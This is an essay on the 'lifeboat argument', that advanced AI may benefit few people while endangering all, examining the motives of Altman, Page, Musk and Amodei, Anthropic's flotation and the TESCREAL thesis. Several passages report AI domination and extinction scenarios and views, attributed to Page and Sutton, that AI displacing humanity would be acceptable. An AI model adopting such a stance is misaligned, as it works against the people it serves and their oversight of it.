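# Who Benefits from Advanced AI: Developers' Motives, Unequal Access and the Lifeboat Argument

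## The lifeboat argument and the ideas it uses

The lifeboat argument is a criticism of how companies are developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that the technology, as companies now pursue it, would bring its greatest benefits (longer lives, enhanced abilities and great wealth) to only a few people, while everyone shared the danger. The technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task.

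Neither AGI nor superintelligence has a settled meaning. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that the builders of AGI do not agree on a definition, and quotes the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The two bear on the lifeboat argument differently, though some writers treat them as the same thing. A system that could replace a competent accountant, translator or laboratory planner would be an AGI, and it would put wages at risk. A superintelligence might find in a month a treatment for ageing that biologists had sought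 for decades, and hopes of very long life depend mainly on such systems.

### Rushkoff's lifeboat

The image comes from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's 2018 Medium essay, *Survival of the Richest*. His hosts had offered him about half his yearly salary as a professor to speak on the future of technology, but his audience, five very rich men from the hedge-fund world, preferred to ask questions. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would fare better as the climate changed, and whether Google was building a home for the brain of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. The head of a brokerage house had almost finished a private bunker, and the group spent the rest of the hour on his question about how to keep control of his guards after "the event", the men's term for whatever disaster would bring society down.

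Rushkoff used the phrase "lifeboat for the elite" about Mars, near the end of the essay. He thought that if a handful of people managed to survive there in a sealed bubble, they would have saved themselves rather than carried humanity onward. He mentioned New Zealand much earlier, as a refuge from the climate. The philosopher John Messerly (2018) joined the two places in *Survival of the Richest*, a commentary that borrowed Rushkoff's title. He described the billionaires fleeing "to Mars, or at least New Zealand" and put the lifeboat phrase directly after.

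AI has a smaller part in the essay. The men wondered whether robots could serve as guards. Rushkoff also counted mind uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer so that the person goes on living there, among the ways of escape. He named Kurzweil and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as men who hoped to do it. But he did not present his listeners as AI developers or describe AI itself as the lifeboat. In a later telling, *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff said that at least two of the same men were billionaires and placed the group in tech investing as well as hedge funds, which brings them closer to the industry but does not make them its engineers.

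His later writing gives AI a larger but somewhat inconsistent role, as both a way to escape and one of the things to flee. Rushkoff (2022), in *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, presented mind uploading as the final escape in a story that sorts everyone into "the saved or the damned". In *Going Meta*, Rushkoff reported that the billionaires are terrified of AI, and that one of them asked him to keep some remarks off the record so that future AIs would not read the book and mark him as an enemy. Rushkoff (2023), in *‘We will coup whoever we want!’*, combined both ideas when he wrote that Altman wants to upload himself if the AIs he helped to build, and now fears, will allow it.

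### Later versions

Accounts of what technology leaders want have since come to include both Mars and superintelligence. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech billionaires are making a risky bet with humanity’s future*, which draws on the writer Adam Becker, lists a superintelligence that solves the world's most pressing problems, a merger with it that brings near-immortality, and a permanent colony on Mars. The list mixes private benefits with public ones, so it is not enough to establish who would have a place in the lifeboat.

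Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) comes closest to a lifeboat argument about AI itself. Thelot compares forecasts of superintelligence with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world, in which a time of trial comes before paradise, and asks who "gets to be saved" this time. Thelot answers that uploading, leaving the body and leaving the planet are offers to people who can pay for them. The evidence comes from present systems, such as facial recognition that misidentifies Black faces and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants. This is a reason to be suspicious about whose interests future systems will serve, but it provides little information about what a treatment for ageing would cost or who would pay.

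In *Transhumanism Should Focus on Inequality, Not Living Forever* (Undark, 2025), the social scientist Jonathan R. Goodman makes a related criticism of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He thinks its rich backers promote work they stand to gain from, and he would rather that effort went into reducing today's health inequalities. His objection would hold even if superintelligence never arrived, because he thinks money and attention are already misdirected.

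In other versions of the argument, AI is the disaster and the lifeboat is a bunker. Futurism's *Just in Case* contrasts "the rest of us" with billionaires who race to build AGI and own the bunkers, passports and gold to ride out the consequences. Fortune (2025) reported on a plan for a bunker proposed by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and according to Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence*, he meant it for the company's researchers. The philosopher Émile Torres has a darker complaint, summarised in Jacobin (2025), that many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a future in which digital beings replace biological humans altogether. Torres and the lifeboat critics often point to the same hopes of uploading, but sharing out the places more fairly would not answer Torres's complaint.

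### The argument in five steps

The lifeboat argument about AI thus has no canonical statement, and the name covers a family of criticisms. Put together, they run as follows:

1. The people who steer AI development want certain goods for themselves, such as very long lives, enhanced abilities or great wealth.
2. These wants shape what they build and how fast they build it.
3. The goods will reach few people.
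4. Everyone bears the risks and costs.
5. Development as they now pursue it is therefore unjust, or at least does not serve most people.

Two of the goods in step 1 go beyond ordinary medicine. Radical life extension slows or reverses ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. A treatment that gave a seventy-year-old woman the body and prospects of a thirty-year-old would count, but a cancer drug that gave her two more years would not. Enhancement raises human abilities above the normal healthy range, as a brain implant would if it let a healthy student remember every page she had read. A hearing implant for a deaf child counts as treatment because it restores a normal ability.

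Steps 1 and 2, the claims about motive and influence, are hard to establish from outside. A review of Rushkoff's later book in The Conversation objected that he had interviewed none of the tech billionaires he wrote about and does not really know what drives them. That is a fair criticism of his portrait of these men, but it does not undermine steps 3 to 5, because a technology can benefit few people while putting many at risk, whatever its makers hoped for. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes how the benefits could be unequal even if nobody wanted that result. After the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast, the economy might grow at a spectacular rate while each person's share of its wealth stayed roughly the same. Owners of AI companies would remain super-rich for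 ever, literally so if someone had solved immortality, and people who had entered the period without capital would remain poor.

The reverse case is just as possible. A developer might work on AI purely from fear of his own death, then sell the resulting medicine cheaply to everyone because that is the largest market. Step 1 would then be true and step 3 false. The claims about motive can still help explain why a narrow outcome might persist, and they can give a reason to discount promises. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) quotes OpenAI's stated goal of AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and how far to believe that statement depends partly on what the people behind it want.

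Step 3 is therefore the decisive factual claim. Garrett Hardin and Onora O'Neill used lifeboats to argue about hunger in the 1970s. Unlike a lifeboat, a drug or a computer program isn't limited to a fixed number of people. If only a few people are to benefit, something must keep the others out, such as price, patents, scarce computing power or a decision by whoever controls the system. A critic has to name the barrier and show that it would last.

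The verdict in step 5 also doesn't follow from the facts in steps 3 and 4 alone. A critic can argue that development does not serve most people just by comparing what a typical person stands to gain and lose, but calling it unjust also requires a moral premise. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which offers a structured way to argue that a system is ethically acceptable, supplies a usable one. It sets two conditions, neither of which refers to anyone's motives: no group of people should bear only risk, and nobody who bears risk for a minimal benefit should go uncompensated. Development would violate the first condition if some people bore a full share of the danger with no prospect of the medicine or the wealth. The second would require compensation for people who gained only a slightly better phone.

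### Denied, harmed or endangered

Critics who use the lifeboat image often treat three complaints as one: that most people would miss a benefit that others get, that they would end up worse off than they are now, and that they face a danger they never agreed to. Each complaint rests on a different comparison, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The complaint of denial compares a person with other people. Suppose a man lives the same eighty years he would have lived without AI, while his richer neighbours live to two hundred. He has lost nothing he had. Goodman's and Thelot's objections are largely of this kind. One reply is that many people would not want the missing good. A commenter on *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a lifespan of 200 or 1,000 years and that most people see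 the wish as a neurosis of the selfish super-rich. The commenter inferred this from the low priority that societies give to longevity. That is weak evidence, because people may well give no priority to something that nobody can yet sell them.

The complaint of harm compares a person's life with AI to the same person's life without it. In the scenario of frozen wealth shares, if the economy grew a hundredfold, a family that kept its tiny share would be a hundred times richer and could complain of denial at most, not harm. But a family that owned nothing and lived on wages could lose all its income if machines took over its work, and that would be harm. Political power creates a graver form of harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers an AGI strong enough to dominate humanity and obedient to whoever controls it, and argues that people with a near-monopoly of such systems might hold far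 more power than any present technology confers. It adds that if many people had access to such an AGI, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. Sharing access to the system would then remedy denial but increase the danger of harm. Sharing the medicines and income that the system produces does not create this danger, so it matters a good deal whether a critic wants to share the system or what it produces.

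The complaint of exposure is that developers put people in danger without their consent. This is wrong even if no disaster follows, just as it is wrong to fire a gun over a crowd even if the bullet hits nobody. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) makes this complaint when it suggests that some of the richest men in the world may be deciding the fate of humanity. The developers have conceded part of the premise. *Keep the Future Human* recounts that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that this sort of uncertainty shifts the burden of proof to those who want to build AGI, who should have to show that its risks are manageable. Sharing the benefits widely would soften the complaint, since people accept a gamble more easily when they stand to win, but it would not amount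 to consent.

### Whose interests count

How much these complaints matter to a person depends on whose good they think should count. A person-affecting view judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. On this view, if an AI project led to billions of additional happy lives in the next century, those lives would not count in its favor, because those people would exist only if the project went ahead. An impersonal view counts all the good a choice brings about, including the good in those additional lives. The additional lives need not be human. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* quotes an argument that total well-being would in the long run be much greater in a world of "digital super-beneficiaries", artificial minds with a very large capacity for well-being, than in a world of life as we know it.

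The impersonal view makes exclusion seem a small harm, because if the few in the boat went on to found an immense and happy civilisation, its total good could outweigh the disappointment of everyone left behind. But the view also makes extinction seem far worse, since the loss would include all the good lives that would otherwise have followed. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions that count this additional loss "further-loss views". The paper contrasts them with "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, and with views that welcome extinction.

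Most lifeboat critics and many defenders of rapid AI development reason in a person-affecting way, about living people and their claims. An old or sick person may have little to lose from a gamble on AI and much to gain, and Bostrom has modelled the timing of superintelligence from the interests of people alive today. Messerly reversed the lifeboat image in his reply to Rushkoff, arguing that humanity will end up with a small lifeboat if it holds back on technology. He argued that human cruelty is older than any transhumanist philosophy, and that unless technology changes human nature quickly, "at most only a few will survive".

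Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, bears on the choice among living people. For a prioritarian, ten more years count for more when they go to someone who would have died at fifty than to someone who would have died at ninety. A simple model values each life by the square root of its length, though any function that flattens out as lives get longer would do. Going from 50 years to 60 then adds about 0.67 units of value, and going from 90 to 100 adds about 0.51. Suppose one rich man goes from 90 years to 1,000. He gains 910 years, as many as 91 people would gain in total if each went from 50 to 60, but under the square-root model his gain is worth only about as much as the gains of 33 such people. The poor therefore count for nearly three times as much as they would in a plain sum of years, but the rich man's extra centuries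 still have great value. A prioritarian can object, as Goodman does, that the same effort would have done more good elsewhere, but has no reason to object to the long life itself if it leaves nobody else worse off.

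## What AI leaders and researchers say they want from AI for themselves

Step 1 of the lifeboat argument is that the people who steer AI want long lives, enhanced abilities or great wealth for themselves. The strongest public evidence for this concerns Sam Altman, who has said that he hopes to take the longevity treatments he is paying for and that he expects to have his mind uploaded. Google's co-founder Larry Page has funded research on ageing, but the funding alone does not show his motive. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, mostly give other reasons for building AI. Musk mostly says he is building it because he fears a rival, and Amodei because he wants to cure disease.

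Wanting to live longer oneself is different from wanting to cure disease for everyone, though one person can want both. An investment alone doesn't show the investor's motive, since someone who puts money into a drug company may hope to take the drug, profit from it or help patients.

### Sam Altman

Altman has funded Retro Biosciences, a company that develops treatments for the diseases of old age. Retro announced itself in 2022 with $180 million, and MIT Technology Review's *Sam Altman invested $180 million into a company trying to delay death* (2023) revealed that all of it came from him. According to an account in Fight Aging!'s *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences* (2023), Altman said he had emptied his bank account to pursue two goals, limitless energy and a longer lifespan.

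Business Insider reported that he hopes to use Retro's therapies himself someday, and that for longevity he takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and tries to eat and sleep well. Step 1 needs statements like this, in which a person says what he wants for himself.

The wish is fairly modest, however. Retro wants to add ten healthy years to the average lifespan, well short of radical life extension. Joe Betts-LaCroix, who runs the company, defended the target in an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. By his estimate, a cure for cancer would lengthen the average life by roughly three years and a cure for heart disease by roughly four, so a gain of ten would exceed both together. Peter Fedichev, a longevity scientist quoted in the same article, thought ten years was too timid a goal and hoped that Retro's staff were more radical in private.

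Altman's hope of using the therapies also doesn't imply that he wants to keep them from others. A company can't raise the average lifespan by treating a few billionaires. When Retro set out to raise $1 billion for trials of three drugs, one of them a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman would contribute again and that the goal was to "reduce human misery". The company's aim doesn't show how much Altman values other people's years of life compared with his own.

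This investment has one direct link to his work on AI. OpenAI partnered with Retro to develop GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins. The company Altman runs therefore built a tool for a company he funds, whose products he hopes to take. This does not show that he pursues AGI to get those products, since OpenAI could have wanted a scientific partner for ordinary business reasons.

Altman's remarks on uploading are harder to interpret. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* described Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers by pumping embalming chemicals into their neck arteries while they were alive under anaesthetic. The procedure would kill them but keep the connections between their brain cells intact. Nectome hoped scientists could later scan those connections and upload the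 customers' minds. Altman was one of 25 people who had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list. He told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

That sentence is a forecast, though joining the list suggests that he also found the prospect attractive. The deposit was fully refundable, the service was not yet for sale, and nobody had shown that memories survive in preserved tissue. Nectome was also using the list to measure demand while it took part in Y Combinator, the start-up programme in which Altman was a leading figure, so by joining he helped a company that his own programme was backing. Altman's own statements support only the narrower claim that he hopes for a drug that works and expects to be uploaded, not the merger with a superintelligence that appears on the Michael Dukakis Institute's list.

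### Larry Page, Elon Musk and the quarrel over AI successors

Page's connection with longevity is Calico, a laboratory for research on ageing that began as a division of Google. National Geographic dates his funding of it to 2013 and places it at the start of a wave of anti-ageing companies with very rich backers. A later one, NewLimit, had help from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, not an AI laboratory. If rich technologists in other businesses fund the same research, an AI leader's funding of it is poor evidence that he went into AI to live longer.

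The best-known account of Page's views comes from Musk, who has an interest in how people hear it. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. On Musk's account, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes the exchange, along with Musk's claim that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI.

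Musk told this story to explain why OpenAI existed, and his case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charitable counterweight to Google. Courthouse News reported that he spoke in a monotone for most of his testimony and became most animated when describing his conversations with Page. This may reflect real feeling, but it cannot confirm the wording of a private conversation years earlier. Before the trial, Jacobin had attributed similar views to Page, including the remark that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", but it said only that he had "reportedly" dismissed efforts to protect humanity.

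If the account is accurate, Page fits the lifeboat image badly, because he would accept the end of humanity so long as AI survived and is not trying to save a place for himself. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), is a firmer example because he has stated a similar position himself. He has said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that people should not resist the succession. He told Jacobin that human understanding and consciousness could continue without biological humans. Sutton is describing what he believes is worth preserving, not asking for a longer life, so Torres's complaint applies to his remarks and the complaint about exclusion does not.

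Musk has said he founded OpenAI out of fear of a rival, Google. He testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology, published before the trial, also reports that Musk worried Google would gain control of the technology and decided to fund a competitor. He told the court that he could have set OpenAI up to make a profit and chose not to, although Quartz (2026) adds that he was open to a small profit-making subsidiary.

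OpenAI's lawyer argued instead that Musk had wanted "the keys to the kingdom" and sued after he failed to get them, as Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* (2026) reported. An opponent made this allegation in court, and Musk has not stated such a motive himself. Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money on it, but he then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, operates for profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. He may have changed his mind, or decided that a profit-making company was the only way left to compete. Either way, the reason he gave for OpenAI in 2015 may not apply to xAI.

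### Dario Amodei and his father's illness

Amodei begins his account of his motives with the death of his father, Riccardo, in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Amodei then moved his graduate studies at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. Big Technology reports that the illness killed half its patients at the time, but that within about four years researchers found a treatment that let doctors cure 95 per cent of cases.

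The experience gradually led Amodei to AI. He studied the retina at Princeton, because it let him observe a whole population of nerve cells at work, and then studied proteins in and around tumours at Stanford. He concluded that understanding the problems of biology would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI might eventually do their work. He left academia for companies that could pay for work on AI, and joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he again said that he had studied living systems to cure disease.

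Amodei's wish is for other people to live longer. He tells the story as a son whose father died too soon, and he does not mention hoping to extend his own life. The wish is personal because it grew out of his father's death, but it is not a wish for private benefit, which the lifeboat argument requires. It also gives him a reason to want faster progress, since by his account a delay of a few years killed his father.

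Some of the evidence for this motive comes from before Amodei had a company to promote. He changed fields and spent years studying retinas and tumour proteins, with little attention from outside his laboratory. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, also told Big Technology that his father's death had shaped his path. Amodei's later retellings are weaker evidence, because the story was useful to him by then, even if it is true. In 2025 he used it to answer people who called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down, and Fortune (2025) reported it as his explanation for reacting so strongly to criticism.

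Amodei has also given other motives. He told Big Technology that as a teenager he ignored the internet boom because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth", which was curiosity rather than altruism. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as quoted by YesPress, he wrote that he focuses on risks because only they stand between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. Curiosity, grief and concern about risk all fit his career, and he may not be able to say which matters most.

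### Profit and power

None of these men gives money as his reason for building AI. Amodei told Fortune's AI editor, Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that the founders had no idea at the start how they would make any. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market flotation shows that the seven co-founders now hold about 240 million shares each, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each stake at about $14 billion before the sale. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent, which would leave each of them almost $3 billion if honoured in full, though Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

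A fortune someone makes later is weak evidence of why they started. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT showed how large the market might be. They do now have a financial stake in the company's continued growth, because the value of their shares depends on it. A critic can use the filing to prove that AI leaders stand to become very rich, but step 1 is a stronger claim because it concerns what they want.

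Power is harder to assess, because the same arrangement can serve opposite purposes. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' own company receives a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters but no right to any money. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, although the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule that trust. Founders would want such a share whether they enjoyed control for its own sake or feared that investors would make Anthropic abandon its safety work.

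Opponents have judged Anthropic's motives more harshly. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei believes AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he wanted rivals to copy his company's safety practices. Huang had a commercial interest in the dispute, because Amodei was calling for limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest published around the time of the flotation, accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart signed it, but so did the heads of other AI companies, including a co-founder of xAI. The accusation deserves a substantive answer, but the motive it describes is one that others have attributed to the company.

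### The people who work there

Founders are a tiny part of the workforce, and their employees may want different things. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, divides the company's employees into effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and "IPO hopefuls", who look forward to the company going public. One person could fit both labels.

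The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press opinion, cites Jasmine Sun's report in The New York Times that nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees became millionaires when the company's flotation raised $81 billion in November 2026. Sun found them less concerned with the money than with what people will do if AI takes all the jobs. This is weak evidence of what first attracted them to the company, because it is easier to be relaxed about money after receiving a lot of it.

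*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives more useful testimony. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before he wrote the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. He still believes that it selects for altruistic people and that Amodei is driven by care for the world. His praise is more credible than a recruiting page because a critic who has left has little reason to flatter his former employer. But this is one man's judgement, and he knew some colleagues well and others hardly at all.

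Zarkesh also explains how an altruistic motive can produce the same behaviour as ambition. If employees think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because falling behind would leave the technology to worse people. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked its lead. The Week reports that a former employee quoted in The Washington Post described similar reasoning, in which staff who believe they are building AI for all humanity think it responsible for the company to acquire more power.

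Such accounts can show that a motive exists in the workforce, but not how common it is. Measuring that would take an anonymous survey of researchers at several companies, with a known sample. The questions would have to force a choice, because almost anyone will agree that they want to cure disease. Better questions would be whether researchers would accept a five-year delay in a treatment they might need themselves if the delay halved the risk of catastrophe, or whether they would do the same work for a quarter of the pay.

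### Why motives are hard to read from outside

Most of the available statements were made with an audience in mind. Anthropic's prospectus, written for investors and regulators, defines the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the 318-page prospectus, and that the company says it cannot promise to achieve that purpose. LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests* reports that the prospectus mentions curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The prospectus also has nearly 100 pages of risk factors. Investors can sue over false figures in a prospectus, but it would be very difficult to prove in court that a stated purpose was insincere.

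Individual employees face a milder form of the same pressure. In a long personal post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic. He said that he was speaking only for himself, but that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. Many people who write about a new employer would do the same without mentioning it. Still, a reader should expect such posts to leave out whatever would embarrass the employer.

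Statements that don't help the speaker therefore deserve more weight. Sutton gained nothing obvious by telling a journalist that consciousness could continue without humans. Altman's remark about uploading his brain made him look eccentric, and it is better evidence of his expectations than a line about helping humanity. But this test favours the strangest things a person has said over the ordinary reasons that may guide most of their work.

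AI leaders' conduct does not establish their motives either. Suppose three people each run an AI company. One wants to be rich, one wants to live to 150, and one sincerely believes her company is the safest in the industry. All three will try to raise money, buy computing power and stay ahead of their rivals, and will say they are doing it for humanity. An outsider could tell them apart only when their aims conflicted, for instance if a safer course meant giving up the lead permanently. Even then, the first two would have a reason to refuse, and so would the third if she thought whoever overtook her would be more reckless.

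## How private motives could steer AI development, and whether they count against it

Step 2 of the lifeboat argument holds that what developers want affects what they build and how fast they build it. This could happen in four ways: an ageing developer might hurry, a developer might prefer general systems to narrow medical tools, laboratories might fill up with people who share one vision, and people who stand to gain might underestimate the risk. If a private motive steers a company, it should have visible effects even when nobody admits to it. Profit and rivalry would produce much of the same behaviour, though, so useful evidence of a private motive would be behaviour that they would not produce.

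### Haste and the last possible moment

A developer who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a personal deadline. If fear of death drove him, he would accept more risk as he grew older or fell ill. He would also care more about when the cure arrived than about who produced it, so he should be glad if a rival got there first. He should oppose a binding agreement that slowed every company equally, whereas a developer who races only because he fears his rivals should welcome one.

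All three motives would lead developers to move quickly, so speed alone is little evidence of which motive they have. Altman and Amodei are also only in their early forties. Unless they expect to fall ill, a delay of a few years would only slightly reduce their chance of living to see the medicine, so fear of death is a weak explanation for their hurry, though it would be a better one for an eighty-year-old.

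The plainest statement of the motive comes from outside the companies, in a 2023 LessWrong post whose author wanted AGI to arrive at "the last possible moment" that would still save the author and the author's close ones from dying. This is a reason to delay AGI as well as to hurry it. If AGI becomes safer the longer researchers study it, the author would want to wait as long as possible without risking a loved one's death.

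The author thought the wish was consistent and close to ordinary morality, since most people care far more about their families than about strangers or the unborn. It conflicts with longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously, because fulfilling it would put every later generation at risk to save some people alive now. The author had never met anyone else who expressed the wish, and had faced suspicion or hostility when raising it in person. The author suggested that many people may secretly share it, and that it may explain part of the dispute between those who want to pause AI and those who want to accelerate it.

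People's silence about this view is poor evidence that they secretly hold it, because they would be just as silent if hardly anyone held it. The replies do show that some people hold it. One commenter agreed completely and did not care about a glorious future without the people they loved. Another would accept their own death and the deaths of their loved ones if a valuable future required it. A third shared the wish but supported a pause, because they were fairly young and confident that AGI built soon would kill everyone. People with the same motive can therefore support opposite policies, depending on their age and how dangerous they think AGI is.

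The author also saw that the wish sets age groups against each other. Suppose AGI would cure ageing as soon as it arrived, and would become safer with every year of preparation. A woman of 85 needs it within a few years. A man of 30 can wait for decades, and he has more years to lose if an early attempt goes wrong. Launching in time to save her would expose him to a danger he could have avoided by waiting. The author doubted that anyone could fairly compensate the people left behind, since money is of little use to someone who dies before AGI arrives. Those people might try to build AGI themselves, but might lack the resources.

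Strictly, the conflict is between people with different numbers of years left to live, so a man of 30 with an incurable cancer is in the same position as the woman of 85. People in countries where lives are short are also in that position, to a lesser degree, though speed would help them only if the treatment reached them. Family ties soften the conflict, because the healthy man may want an earlier date for his grandmother's sake and she may want a later one for his. But a developer who chose the date to suit his own family would also be choosing it for every other family.

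### Why companies build general systems

Someone who only wanted to live longer might build narrow tools that design proteins or search for drugs, as OpenAI did for Retro. *Keep the Future Human* questions whether new medicines require AGI rather than AI in general. A company guided by the wish for long life would put its computing power into biology even when other uses paid better, and would accept narrow tools if they worked. A founder might still choose AGI because he thought nothing less could defeat ageing in time. In that case, his forecast would explain the choice as much as his wish to live longer would.

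Profit explains the choice more simply. A company with a general system can try every market at once, and *Keep the Future Human* argues that the real aim is to replace workers, since less capable AI can already make them more productive. Labour costs are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions of dollars a year. An employer will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, which is more than the worker would pay for a productivity tool. A company with this aim would begin with expensive work that people do on computers, such as programming, and the leading companies have indeed sold coding tools long before any treatment for ageing.

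Engineers could also have drifted towards general systems for technical reasons, even if nobody wished to live for ever. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, developers largely abandoned expert systems, which followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow applications, because deep learning proved more effective. Deep learning trains large networks on data, and the same methods work for many tasks.

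Focusing on AGI may be a mistake, whatever the motive. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give good reasons for the goals they pursue. This objection would apply equally to developers with selfless motives.

### Shared visions and the TESCREAL thesis

A laboratory can select for its founders' beliefs without anybody planning it. If the founders believe that superintelligence will abolish death, people who find the idea absurd will mostly apply elsewhere, and those inside will seldom hear it challenged. New recruits would then hold unusual views before the company had paid them or given them shares. If money alone attracted them, their views should instead resemble those of other well-paid engineers.

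The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have made the best-known claim of this kind. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an early libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform history
- Cosmism, the hope that posthuman minds will spread through the universe
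- Rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong
- Effective Altruism
- longtermism

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the TESCREAL ideologies "a central reason" why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue AGI. Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google want profit but considered this only part of the explanation. Gebru and Torres went further in a 2024 paper. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they trace the ideals behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that racist and other discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building it.

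The paper's best evidence concerns early funding. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, DeepMind's founders secured an investment from the billionaire Peter Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Profit alone does not explain that investment well, because AGI had no visible market in 2010 and a meeting about the singularity was an unlikely place to look for one. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist.

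The thesis is less convincing about the present, because investors need no ideology to want a product that might earn trillions of dollars. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres makes the claim about origins, writing that the race emerged out of the movement. This version is easier to defend, since ideology could have launched the companies even if profit now drives them.

The label also covers people who want opposite things. Torres applies it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wants AI research to stop, and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. Torres replies that both start from the same vision of a future transformed by advanced technology. That may explain why both men think AGI matters so much, but it doesn't explain why they disagree about whether to build it.

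Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts part of the thesis, agreeing that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without stating them. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would find Republicans and Democrats much alike, because both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, although an effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. This defends people who try to make AI safe better than it defends those who build AGI, since a danger of extinction is not in itself a reason to build anything.

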